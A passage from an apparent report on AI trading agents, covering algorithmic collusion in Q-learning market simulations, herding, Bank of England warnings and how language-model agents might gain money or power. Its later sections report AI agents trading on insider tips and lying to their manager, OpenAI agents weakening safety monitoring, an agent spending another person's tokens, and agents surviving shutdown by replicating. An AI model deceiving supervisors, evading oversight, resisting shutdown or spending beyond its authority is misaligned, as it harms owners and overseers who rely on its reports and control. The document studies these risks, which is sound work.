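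*AI could shrink trader roles*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that decision-makers at DekaBank and BNP Paribas's asset management arm considered AI suitable for hedging, bond markets and the management of risk positions. One wondered whether to replace ten traders with "eight agents, one AI engineer and one risk manager". A person would still supervise the agents, but one risk manager could hardly examine every decision they make.

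Evidence of what firms do falls between these views. Nearly half of the firms in one survey regularly used generative AI in November 2026, but they had given it little freedom (reported in Lyudvig 2026, *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*). Large American banks had begun to assign agents to jobs in trading, treasury and wealth management by July (Almazora 2026, *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers*). But adoption of agents slowed among asset managers and private equity firms, even as they planned to spend an average of $103 million each on AI over the following year (Randall 2026, *AI spending in asset management tops $100m as agent adoption stalls*).

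These reports are easier to reconcile if we distinguish analysing trades from making them. The quantitative investors in *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* (Mannix, 2026) wanted agents to help human managers by examining investments, risks and portfolio choices on a large scale. A firm can spend a great deal on this work without letting an agent place any orders.

A-Team Insight, a financial technology publication, describes trading systems with three layers. Fast, predictable programs execute orders and make markets. Learning systems adjust those programs' settings within fixed limits. Language-model agents form the top layer. They warn traders about risks that the other models miss and help them set up and supervise strategies, while people decide what to do. This resembles the earlier idea of a large, slow model adjusting a small, fast one, except that a person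 still stands between them.

Professional and retail use differ mainly in whether a person supervises the agent. A fund manager who let an agent trade alone could be exposing positions worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and would have to explain any loss to clients and perhaps to a regulator. A Robinhood customer who turns off approvals risks only a deposit and doesn't have to explain losses to anyone. Individuals can therefore try fully autonomous trading well before institutions are comfortable with it, and for now the agents with the most freedom probably trade some of the smallest accounts.

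## Collusion and herding among trading programs that learn

One account with $8,000 can hardly move a share price, but thousands of such accounts can if they all buy or sell at once. Programs can act together without exchanging messages. Some learn by trial and error that they earn more when they compete less, which economists call tacit collusion. This weakens the competition that normally keeps trading profits down, and the programs make extra profit at other traders' expense. Other programs react in the same way to the same news, which is called herding. Herding keeps traders' mistakes from cancelling out, and the programs can lose money too.

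### Why rivals would gain by trading less

Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, built a simulated market to see whether learning programs would collude. In each period, the participants trade an asset that expires when the period ends, like an option on its last day. There are four kinds of participant:

- Speculators (two in the main version) know exactly what the asset will be worth and choose how much to buy or sell.
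- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts.
- Price-based investors ignore news about the asset. They buy when its price is below the long-run average and sell when it is above.
- A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and noise traders, but not who sent which part. It sets a price that keeps its own position small and the price reasonably accurate.

A speculator earns the difference between the asset's value and its price, multiplied by the amount traded. Suppose the asset is worth $1 more than usual, and each unit the speculators buy raises the price by 0.2 cents, about as much as in the main simulations. The table leaves out noise.

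| | A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 167 | 167 | $0.67 | $55.56 | $55.56 |
| Both hold back | 125 | 125 | $0.50 | $62.50 | $62.50 |
| Only B holds back | 188 | 125 | $0.63 | $70.31 | $46.88 |

When both compete, neither can gain by changing only its own order. Each would earn 12.5% more if both traded less, but then either A or B could make almost $8 more by buying 188 units while the other kept its order small. Human traders might solve this problem by agreeing on a limit and watching each other, but the simulated speculators cannot make agreements or see each other's orders.

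### How the speculators learn

Each speculator uses Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a table with an estimate of the long-run profit from each possible order in each situation. A situation consists of the last price, the last value and the current value. With 31 price levels, 10 possible values and 15 order sizes, the table has 46,500 entries. After each trade, the program updates one of them:

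new estimate = 0.99 × old estimate + 0.01 × (profit + 0.95 × best estimate in the next situation)

At first, the program mostly picks orders at random to find out what they earn. Over time, it makes fewer random choices and more often picks the order with the highest estimated earnings. Dou and colleagues ran each experiment 1,000 times and stopped a run only when no speculator's strategy had changed for a million periods in a row.

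### Punishment triggered by the price

When there is little noise and there are many price-based investors, the last price shows roughly how much the speculators traded. If the asset's value rose by $1 and its price by only 50 cents, both speculators must have held back, but if the price rose by 63 cents, at least one of them probably traded more.

The programs learned to use this information, although nothing in them represents a rival. During the random phase, large orders earn the most, so both programs start to favour them. Once both place large orders all the time, profits fall and the estimates for large orders slowly decline. Through occasional exploration, the programs then find that small orders earn more after a moderate price move. When both trade small amounts in that situation, the next price move is also moderate, so they continue to trade small amounts. After a large price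 move, large orders still have the highest estimates, so both programs trade heavily for a while and earn less, which works as a punishment for whichever one traded too much.

In these runs, the speculators gained about 75% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made, which put their earnings about 10% above the competitive level. To find out how, Dou and colleagues disturbed the market after the programs had finished learning. An unexpected noise trade equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order had no effect on later trading. Shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all led the speculators to trade more heavily in the next period, by similar amounts. This pattern is consistent with a trigger, because a gradual response would have grown with the shock.

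In another test, the researchers forced one speculator to trade more for a single period. It earned more and the other earned less, but in the next period both traded heavily and profits fell for both. When the researchers removed the last price from the programs' tables, the extra profit fell to zero. This is strong evidence that the programs had used the price to deter each other from trading more.

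### A learning bias in noisy markets

When there is a lot of noise, neither speculator can infer much from the price about what the other did, so punishment can't work. The speculators still earned more than the competitive profit because of a flaw in how they learn.

Suppose a program correctly estimates that a small order earns $54 on average and a large one $55. Then the noise traders happen to buy at the same time as the program, and its large order loses $60. Leaving out future profits, the new estimate for a large order is 0.99 × 55 − 0.01 × 60, or $53.85. This is lower than the estimate for a small order, so the program stops placing large orders and has little chance to correct the estimate. If the noise traders had sold and the large order had earned $170, the estimate would have risen to $56.15. The program would then have kept placing large orders, and ordinary results would have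 brought the estimate back down.

Bad luck distorts a program's estimate of an order's profit for longer than good luck does. Noise affects large orders more, so the programs tend to abandon them too early. Since each program earns more when the other trades less, both profit when they make this mistake. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity", and they call collusion through the price trigger "artificial intelligence".

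More noise reduced the extra profit from price triggers but increased the extra profit from the learning bias. When the researchers forced one speculator in the noisy market to trade more, the other did not react, even though it had lost money.

### Who pays, and what happens to prices

The speculators' gains came from different people depending on the amount of noise. The table gives average results per period from simulations with many price-based investors. The market maker roughly broke even in all of them.

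| Noise (standard deviation) | Each speculator | Price-based investors | Noise traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0.1) | +54 | −108 | about 0 |
| High (100) | +54 | −88 | −20 |
| Very high (250) | +54.5 | +16 | −125 |

Speculators who know the asset's value would win most of this money from people who don't, however fiercely they competed with each other. In the low-noise market, collusion accounts for only about 5 of the 54 each speculator wins.

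Dou and colleagues also found that more collusion harmed the market in three ways under both mechanisms. It lowered price informativeness, which is the variance of the speculators' combined order divided by the variance of the noise traders' order. It reduced liquidity, which is higher when an extra noise trade changes the market maker's position less. It also increased mispricing, the average gap between the asset's price and its value.

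Collusion can reduce the accuracy of prices proportionally more than it raises profit. In the worked example, competing speculators push the price up by 67 cents when the value rises by $1, leaving an error of 33 cents. If they collude well enough to get three-quarters of the possible extra profit, the price rises by about 58 cents and the error is 42 cents. The error grows by a quarter, while the speculators' profit grows by roughly a tenth.

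### How far the simulation can be trusted

The price trigger appeared reliably only in very quiet markets. By my reading of the published settings alone, this condition is important, because random trades had a standard deviation of less than about three units, while the speculators' combined order was typically more than 200.

Trading firms seldom get such a clear view of one another through prices.

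The learning bias works at more realistic levels of noise, but the profit figures are weaker evidence for it than they seem. The programs could choose from only 15 order sizes, ranging from slightly below the cartel's order to slightly above the competitive one (about 121 to 171 units in the worked example). Two programs picking at random from this range would earn about 8.5% more than competing speculators, which is close to what the trained programs earned. Above-competitive profit in a noisy market could therefore partly reflect the range of orders available. The price-trigger result still holds because the tests with forced trades support it.

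Training also took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one period per second, the shortest run would take more than three years of normal trading days, and the longest about 8,500 years. Firms would therefore train such programs in simulators, as Dou and colleagues point out. But a firm's private simulator does not contain its rivals' programs, so what the programs learned would have to carry over to opponents they had not trained against. This is more plausible if several firms bought the same software.

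Researchers disagree about whether better algorithms would collude more or less. *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (2024) found no consensus that collusion emerges naturally, and described work that blames it on unsophisticated programs that explore poorly. On that view, collusion should decline as programs improve. However, *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms* describes newer product-pricing programs that reach above-competitive prices after much less training than Q-learning needs. Those programs sell goods in markets without hidden information, so the finding may not apply to trading, but it is a reason not to assume that better programs will collude less.

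Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objected that collusion means a secret agreement, while the researchers deny that there was any agreement or intent. He has a point about ordinary usage, but Dou and colleagues define collusion by its results. Under their definition, speculators collude when they earn more than they would by competing and each could gain for one period by trading more, at the others' expense. The choice of definition doesn't change how much investors lose, but it makes a large legal difference, because antitrust enforcers look for communication or shared intent, and these programs have neither.

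### Language models and an asset of known value

Q-learning programs learn from scratch and need millions of trades to develop a consistent strategy. Language models already have tendencies from their training data, so copies of one model may act alike from the first trade.

In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) tested such models at Caltech in an experiment known for producing bubbles among people. Each trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash and trades for 30 periods. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenters buy back every share for 14 units.

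The share is worth 14 throughout. Its average dividend is 0.7, which is the interest on 14 units of cash, so a trader who pays more than 14 would do better on average to keep the cash. People regularly pay much more, often hoping to sell at an even higher price.

The researchers ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and another 19 markets with human traders. The copies received the same instructions, did not know who the other traders were, and could write notes to themselves for the next round. The researchers reported the average squared difference between the price and 14. The table gives the square root of that average, which is easier to interpret.

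| Traders | Typical gap from 14 | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Well below 14, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise with no crash |
| People (average price) | 20.7 | Large bubble |

Even the worst model stayed much closer to the right price than people did. Henning and colleagues also found that the models' strategies varied less than people's. They then ran three markets that mixed all six models, with four copies of each model. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third had a noticeable bubble, with heavier trading near the end, as in human markets. Models that price an asset sensibly among their own copies can evidently still take part in a bubble when they trade with different models.

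The low variety is partly a result of the design, since 20 copies of one model with the same instructions will behave more alike than 20 people. Real customers give their agents different goals and amounts of money. The task also has a correct answer that a trader can work out from the instructions, and economists have written about experiments like it since the 1980s, so the models' training data probably included accounts of them. Three markets per model is a small sample. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably do the calculation even more easily.

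### When many accounts share a few models

Nobody can calculate the correct price of a real share in this way. If many agents agree on an estimate, they will push the price towards it, whether the estimate is good or bad. Markets can produce sensible prices even when individual traders are naive, but, as *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains, the argument for this depends on the traders' errors being independent, and agents that run on the same model may make the same errors.

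Suppose N agents each misjudge a share's value by typically s, and any two agents' errors have a correlation of r. The typical error of their average estimate is

s × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

If 200,000 agents, about the number of agent accounts at Robinhood, each have a typical error of 10% and their errors are independent, their average is off by only about 0.02%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.25, the average is off by 5%, the same as for four independent agents. Adding more accounts barely reduces the error, because they tend to make the same mistakes.

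The effect on prices depends on how much money the agents move. If each of these accounts sold $650 of the same stock on the same day, they would sell $130 million in total. For the earlier example of a stock that trades $1 billion a day, the square-root law implies a fall of about 0.7%. If each agent instead bought or sold at random, most of the orders would cancel out, and the price would typically move by about 0.03%. Because a 0.7% fall is far from a crash, today's retail agents are probably too small to destabilise a large company's shares, though they could destabilise shares that rarely trade. The risk will grow if professional firms give similar agents much larger accounts.

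Different models, instructions and data would all reduce the correlation, but a shared schedule would increase it. If thousands of customers tell their agents to check the market every morning, the agents will read the same headlines at about the same time.

Newer work with other kinds of program is less reassuring than the Caltech experiment. Goldstein summarised a second study with Dou and Ji in slides on the website of the ECB, the euro area's central bank. In that study, the speculators are programs that plan ahead instead of only reacting. They learned to buy together, which created a bubble, and then to sell together, which caused a crash-like reversal. Prices became more volatile and the market more fragile.

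The two results conflict less than they seem to. The language models had 30 periods and a value they could calculate, and nobody trained them on the profits from that market. The planning programs learned from their own profits which price paths paid best. Further training on trading profits might make a language model behave more like the planning programs, but neither experiment tested that.

People herd even without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that borrow heavily to pursue similar strategies in several countries' government bonds. The Bank's market contacts said that some of these funds contributed to a rise in French borrowing costs when they cut their positions. A fair test of AI agents would therefore compare them with people who already crowd into the same trades, rather than with traders who decide independently.

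### The Bank of England's warnings and ideas

The Bank's tone changed within about a year. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that AI in financial markets did not currently pose a systemic risk, but that herding could pose one (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). In April 2026, the Bank rejected a parliamentary committee's description of its approach as "wait-and-see" and said it was testing for herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

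Breeden (2026) gave the fullest statement on trading in *Agents of change*, a speech at the end of June. She said that trading firms still used autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Her main worry was that agents would respond alike to the same triggers and make a stressed market more volatile, especially if their objectives drifted. She said the question for central banks was now both whether firms can use models well and whether the system can observe and contain what the models do together.

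Some of the measures she discussed had begun, while others were only topics for research.

| Measure | Stage in Breeden's speech |
|---|---|
| Simulations to find which features of agents cause herding | Experiments under way with other central banks |
| A "digital twin" of the financial system to test how participants interact | A possible use of AI by central banks |
| Agents whose objectives include public policy goals | A question the simulations could explore |
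| Market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models | A question the simulations could explore |

The simulations are part of a project that the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, is running with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) describes an artificial market in which language models act as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to compare these models with programs that follow simple rules, look for the causes of correlated behaviour, and see whether the models amplify shocks. They also want to test ways of changing the models' behaviour. The project began in June 2026, and BIS lists it as ongoing.

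In November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). His warning combines the two problems that the academic experiments study separately. He had already said in his 2024 speech that a program with no goal except profit could lead to collusion.

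The November *Financial Stability Report* looks at AI more broadly. Its summary says that recent incidents have shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of interacting agents. It connects this mainly with cyber and operational risks, and with the financial system's growing dependence on the same technologies and providers. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the committee had also examined how markets behave when many agents respond to similar information.

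Existing circuit breakers stop everyone's trading after a large price move. A market-wide halt for AI would stop only AI agents, so an exchange would have to know which orders came from them, but an order that a customer's agent sends through a broker can look just like one the customer typed. A halt could also remove buyers when they are most needed, as happened in 2010 when many firms stopped quoting at the same time. It would work best if the faulty agents were mostly selling, but nobody could be sure of that in advance.

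Such a switch would not stop quiet collusion, because speculators who hold back make prices respond too little and would never trigger a control that looks for sudden moves. Removing the last price from the programs' tables stopped price-trigger collusion in the simulation, but real programs need prices to trade. It might be more practical to copy the researchers' test by making one program trade too much in a simulator and checking whether the others retaliate. The test would miss the learning bias, which produces no retaliation.

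Objectives that include public policy goals could in principle address both problems. For example, a firm could penalise its agent for selling when the market is falling. But a firm that did this alone would lose profit to its rivals, so the rule would probably have to apply to all firms, and someone would have to set the size of the penalty.

### What coordination adds to a program's power

Collusion weakens one of the explanations for why trading programs stay powerless, because it undoes some of the competition that limits their profits. In the model above, n competing speculators leave a cartel room to multiply their combined profit by

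(n + 1)² / 4n

With perfect collusion, two speculators would each earn 1.125 times what they would earn by competing. The multiple is about 2.8 for nine speculators and more than 25 for a hundred. Coordination is harder in a larger group, and in the low-noise simulations the speculators captured a smaller share of the possible gain as their number rose from four to nine. But because the possible gain is larger, nine programs that captured only a tenth of it would each earn about 18% more than by competing, compared with about 10% more for the pair in the main simulation.

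Any profit from collusion would go to the programs' owners, like other trading profits. Two Q-learning speculators can coordinate on order sizes, but that coordination does not let them keep the money or stop an engineer from retraining them.

Owners could still strengthen the effect unintentionally. A firm that tests several versions of a program will normally keep the most profitable one. If that version earns more because it has learned to hold back, the firm is selecting for collusion and mistaking it for skill. Its staff might have no reason to investigate a program that makes steady money and breaks no limit. Pension savers and other investors would trade at slightly worse prices, with no particular order, message or trader to complain about.

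## What language-model agents change about gaining power

An ordinary trading program can only send orders, and it contains no information about what else money could buy. A language model with a few general tools can write to people, run code and make purchases, and its training data covers companies, computers and governments in detail. Whether an agent built on one stays powerless therefore depends much more on the other three factors: the limits around it, the profits the market allows, and the people who own the money.

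### Actions outside the market

*SoK* (2026), a survey of the security of autonomous financial agents, defines such an agent as language-model software that holds assets or payment credentials and plans and carries out transactions without needing approval for each one. The software must also interact with outside systems such as exchanges, payment networks or other agents. The definition excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules. It also excludes an agent whose customer confirms every trade, though that agent would qualify if the customer turned approvals off.

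Suppose an agent owns shares in a company and expects its chief executive to do badly. An older trading program could affect the executive's job only by moving the share price, which would take a long chain of correct predictions. An agent with an email account could write to the directors, send its analysis to a journalist, or pay a specialist for a critical report. Activist investors do all of this, and none of it requires much forecasting.

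Language-model agents used to have trouble paying people. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) quotes a source calling agents' inability to hold and spend money a "huge limiting factor", and lists efforts by Coinbase, Stripe, Visa and Mastercard to remove it. Robinhood's credit card for agents is another.

An agent that can pay still needs someone who will sell to it. *AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports that Amazon and JPMorgan were blocking agents that could already pay in cryptocurrency. The action space of an agent with a browser and a wallet therefore depends largely on what other companies accept, and can grow or shrink without any change to the model.

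### Limits that a customer can relax

Brokers and exchanges apply their risk limits to a language-model agent as they would to any other trader. The limits closest to the agent are weaker because many are settings that the customer can change. A Robinhood customer, for example, can turn off trade approvals at any time.

An older program also has no way to ask for a looser limit, whereas a language-model agent writes to the person who controls the setting. It might report that it found a good trade overnight but missed a $40 gain while waiting for approval. If that happens every week, a sensible customer may well stop requiring approval. The agent would then have gained some freedom just by reporting accurately, without planning to escape supervision.

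*Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) separates an agent's reasoning from its authority. An agent with access to orders can lose money immediately, while a research agent that makes the same forecasts but can only read data cannot place an order. This distinction is useful because a customer can limit an agent's authority without judging how good its reasoning is.

Such a limit is best placed where the agent cannot change it. ABC News reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had disclosed two recent cases in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends putting spending caps, approved recipients and time limits as close to the wallet as possible, so that they still work if the software directing the agent misbehaves. In a basic cryptocurrency wallet, anyone with the private key, a secret number that authorises payments,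 can spend the entire balance, and so can an agent that has the key.

### Income from trading and other work

The market limits a language model's profits just as it limits any other trader's. A better forecaster could earn much more, because maximum profit grows with the cube of the edge, but the published trading tests have not established that language-model agents have any edge.

An agent with general tools could also earn money outside the market, where the square-root law does not apply. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI systems could pay for their own operation. It calls an agent self-funding when its expected income covers the cost of running the model, renting computers, using paid tools, making transactions and retrying failed tasks.

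Qu and colleagues offer only weak evidence that agents can do this. In one test, a leading agent completed only 2.5% of freelance projects to an acceptable standard. Another agent reportedly published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. The paper also mentions a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week, so an agent with the blog's income and that model's costs would make about $32 a week before other expenses. Current models are considerably better at long tasks than the ones in the freelance test. But as more agents do the same work, its price will probably fall, much as trading profits shrink when rivals have the same forecast.

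### Answers about power and shutdown

Any current chatbot can answer Carlsmith's two questions, about having more computing power and about resisting shutdown, which no trading formula can do. The chatbot might write that more computing power would let it run more copies of itself, and that if it resisted shutdown, it would alarm its operators and probably lose its access.

Strategic awareness requires a model to use the answers to these questions in its plans, not just give them. A chatbot that explains shutdown to a student only produces text. In an agent, the same kind of text helps determine the next tool request, so an agent that knows about its overseers needs little more to act on that knowledge. The best-known test of whether a model would do so is set at a trading firm.

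### The insider-trading test of 2023

In *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (2023), Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn had GPT-4 act as Alpha, a trading agent at WhiteStone, a fictional firm under pressure to perform better. A colleague told Alpha about an unannounced merger that would make one company's shares very profitable to buy. Alpha had also been told that management disapproved of insider trading. It could buy the shares or not, and then had to report to its manager, Amy.

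GPT-4 bought the shares in about three-quarters of the runs. When it did, it hid the real reason from Amy about nine times in ten, usually by crediting its own market analysis. Nobody had told it to lie. *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cited the result as a warning about regulatory risk and urged researchers to investigate such behaviour before firms deploy trading agents.

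These rates showed that a model could break a rule and hide the violation from its supervisor when its instructions suggested neither. GPT-4 is now very old, so they are not an estimate of how often a current agent would do this.

### The same test with a team of agents

In *When Agents Collude*, Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with seven open-weight models of 8 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families. They compared a single agent with a team of three copies of the same model. In the team, Maya gathered information, Noah recommended a strategy, and Elena decided on the trade and reported to the manager.

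The researchers also varied the instructions, which were ethical, neutral, profit-maximising or ruthless, and tested five situations: a threat to the organisation's survival, a high chance of getting caught, a low chance of getting caught, a strong earlier refusal to use the tip, and a weak earlier refusal. Each model went through every combination 100 times as a single agent and 100 times as a team, for 14,000 runs of each kind across all models.

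| | Single agent | Team of three |
|---|---|---|
| Traded on the tip | 35.4% | 68.2% |
| Misreported the reason, if it traded | 90.8% | 91.4% |
| Kept up the deception under questioning, if it misreported | 96.5% | 99.8% |
| Did all three, as a share of all runs | 31.0% | 62.2% |

Teams were about twice as likely to do all three, almost entirely because they traded on the tip more often. Once an agent or team had made the trade, it nearly always hid the reason.

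Teams also responded less to ethical instructions. When the organisation's survival was at stake, single agents given those instructions traded on the tip in 10% of runs, compared with 91% for teams. The division of labour may explain part of the difference. Maya's job included passing on private market information, so Elena received the tip as part of a colleague's recommendation rather than as a suspicious message. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of having several agents from that of these job descriptions.

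Onyame and colleagues then trained the models on general examples of honesty that did not involve insider trading, and afterwards used a small, honest model to guide each model's further training. After both steps, teams kept up a deception in 15% of all runs, down from 62%. Among runs with ethical instructions and a threat to the organisation, the rate fell from 80% to 3%. Among those with ruthless instructions, teams still kept up a deception in a quarter of runs.

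Another language model judged whether each run was deceptive, and a person who checked 700 runs agreed with it every time. The scores are therefore probably accurate, but it is less clear how well they apply to real trading. The agents faced one artificial scenario, and the models are much weaker than the ones brokers now offer.

### Wrongdoing for the firm's profit

A human trader who used such a tip might be hoping for a bonus. In these tests, the firm received all the gains, and successful deception gave the agent no money, computing power or new permissions. The agents acted wrongly while pursuing an assigned goal, which is different from seeking power for themselves.

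Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, argues that the 2023 experiment does not show that the model had a deceptive aim of its own. The researchers supplied the role, the pressure and the goal, and GPT-4 continued the story. It also chose its words partly at random, and one evasive sentence can lead to others because the model reads its own earlier text. The point about the supplied role is stronger than the one about randomness, which could explain an occasional lie but hardly lies in nine cases out of ten.

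Shkolnikov reused the setting with two newer open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6, and measured how strongly each preferred to deny having had inside information. When Amy did not already know about the tip, the preference for denial was 33 percentage points stronger in Gemma and 13 points stronger in Qwen than when she did. Both models were thus more inclined to lie when the lie could work, though the exact sizes mean little because nearly all of the effect came from positively worded questions.

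In another experiment, Shkolnikov gave the agent the goal of maximising quarterly returns. This raised Gemma's preference for concealment by 12 points when concealment protected the gains, and by 3 points when it would forfeit them. An agent simply pursuing returns should have become more honest in the second case. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory, because the models did not reliably recognise which outcome would lose money. It at least suggests that the models were partly imitating how a greedy trader behaves.

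He concludes that no existing experiment has identified a deceptive objective that belongs to the model itself. That seems right, but it is only partly reassuring. Carlsmith's definition of a planner applies regardless of where the objective came from, and an agent can mislead a supervisor just as effectively when its goal isn't its own. By hiding the trade, the agents avoided attention that might have led Amy to restrict them. It is unknown whether they would have used this freedom to gain more money or control, because each run ended soon after the manager's question.

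### Who controlled the agents' money

According to their publicity, several AI agents have already had large sums in their names. The most famous is Truth Terminal, a chatbot that posts on X. In July 2024, a venture capitalist gave it $50,000 in cryptocurrency. It later promoted GOAT, a joke currency that other people had created, and the chatbot's holdings rose above $832,000, according to IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia.

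Andy Ayrey, who created the bot Truth Terminal, said publicly that he managed its wallet. According to IQ.wiki's *Truth Terminal*, the law treated the assets as his personal property, which caused him tax problems, and he set up a foundation to manage the bot's wallets and intellectual property. He has also asked the bot what it wants and tried to carry out the answers. Truth Terminal's posts influenced how people spent their money, which gave it some power that no execution algorithm has, but it needed Ayrey to turn any of that influence into a payment.

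The amounts can also shrink quickly. In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) put the assets under Truth Terminal's management at $17,485 in November 2025, though they had no public wallet address for checking its trades. The treasury of Eliza, a better-funded trading agent, peaked at about $23 million and had fallen to $139,000 by then.

Eliza had raised money by selling its own digital token. At their peak, the tokens were worth a total of $2.7 billion, about 118 times the most its treasury ever held. Most of the apparent wealth therefore belonged to people betting on the agent's popularity. Across 11 such projects, more than 900,000 token holders had lost a combined $192 million by the end of February 2026.

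All ten projects in the researchers' wider survey had identifiable teams or DAOs, which are organisations run by votes of token holders. Only three actively traded with pooled money, and even there Yu and colleagues could not confirm that software had started the trades, because a public record shows that a wallet made a payment but not whether a person authorised it. The developers of Eliza's software told them that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight.

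An agent called Luna has more ordinary business responsibilities. The owners of Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, gave it $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired staff. It also made scheduling mistakes and placed large, unnecessary orders.

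People supplied everything that required a legal identity. The founders of Andon Labs, the company behind the experiment, signed the lease, as Good Morning America's *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* reported. The company also formally employs the two full-time workers Luna hired and guarantees their pay, according to Fortune (2026). Luna decides how to use the shop's budget, which is much more control than a trading program has over its profits, but Luna's owners can take the budget away.

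An agent can also spend money without the owner's permission. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that a research model had run out of test tokens during a coding task and used some from another person's wallet, according to Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026). The tokens had no market value, and the model used them to finish its task instead of saving them for later, but they still belonged to someone else.

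### An agent that starts with $10,000

Suppose a customer gives an agent $10,000 and tells it to make as much money as possible. This is a generous starting amount, since Robinhood's agent accounts averaged about $1,000 in July 2026, according to figures in *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*. Suppose also that the agent reinvests every gain and pays no tax or running costs.

| Target | Roughly comparable to | Yearly return needed to reach it in 10 years | Time at 10% a year | Time at 66% a year |
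|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | Luna's starting budget | 26% | 24 years | 4.5 years |
| $1 million | Ten such budgets | 58% | 48 years | 9 years |
| $100 million | One asset manager's planned AI spending for a year | 151% | 97 years | 18 years |
| $10 billion | The Medallion fund | 298% | 145 years | 27 years |

The last column uses Medallion's average return before fees. Even at that rate, the agent would need nine years to make its first million. The upper rows of the table are more realistic than the lower ones, because market impact would reduce the agent's returns long before it had $10 billion.

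Running costs matter most at the beginning. A model that costs a dollar an hour would cost $8,760 a year to run continuously. An agent that earned 66% on $10,000 would make $6,600 in the first year and finish with $7,840 after paying its running costs. It would have about $4,250 after the second year and run out of money in the third. To break even, it would need to start with about $13,300 at that return, or $87,600 at a 10% return. Running the model for an hour each trading day would cut the cost to about $250 a year, but the agent would have much less time for research.

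Tax also slows the growth. If the owner withdraws 30% of each year's gain to pay it, a 66% return becomes about 46%, and the first million takes 12 years.

An agent could also try to get rich through risky bets. In a fair game, the chance of turning $10,000 into $1 million before going broke is at most 1%. If 1,000 customers let their agents try this, up to about ten agents could succeed through luck, while nearly all the others would lose everything. An agent's account may therefore grow very large without any improvement in AI trading, and its owner would probably struggle to believe that the agent had no skill.

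A large balance would help the agent gain power only if it could use the money, which requires other people and companies to cooperate at each stage.

| Stage | Who has to cooperate | What could weaken this barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Opening and funding an account | A customer and a broker | A cryptocurrency wallet needs no verified identity |
| Trading without approval | The customer | The customer can change one setting |
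| Taking profits out | The customer, the broker and usually a bank | The customer could give the agent access to payments |
| Paying for the model and its computers | An AI company and a hosting company | Some of these companies accept cryptocurrency |
| Buying goods and services | The sellers | Payment companies are building tools for agents |
| Renting premises and employing people | A person or company that can sign contracts | An owner may sign whatever the agent proposes |
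| Keeping the money if the owner objects | The broker and, in a dispute, the courts | The agent might have the only copy of a wallet's key |

A customer of an ordinary broker controls most of these stages. If the customer disconnects the agent after the account reaches $1 million, the customer keeps all the money.

A cryptocurrency wallet removes more of the barriers than a brokerage account does, but it does not make an agent independent. The agent's operators can still shut down the model or the computers it runs on, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. Qu and colleagues say that a self-funding agent can also be shut down if it depends on one hosting company. To survive, it would have to keep copies running elsewhere and replace them faster than people removed them. They think current technology could make this possible fairly soon, although they admit that agents still make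 too many errors over long tasks to support themselves reliably.

### One willing person

The rules on access and ownership still appear to work. In the documented businesses and treasuries, people supplied the money, signed the contracts or ran the organisation behind the agent. Even an agent that had earned a lot of money would have trouble renting an office. An agent needs cooperation at several stages, and a refusal at any of them can stop it. Amazon and JPMorgan have shown that large companies are prepared to refuse.

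But people chose these rules and have commercial reasons to relax them. Customers want automations that trade overnight, shops want sales, and payment companies want fees on purchases by agents. Each change can be reasonable by itself. *Where AI meets blockchain* (Wu, 2026) observes that the people who wrote cryptocurrency rules did not expect software to carry out transactions with no human involved, and that policy is still adapting.

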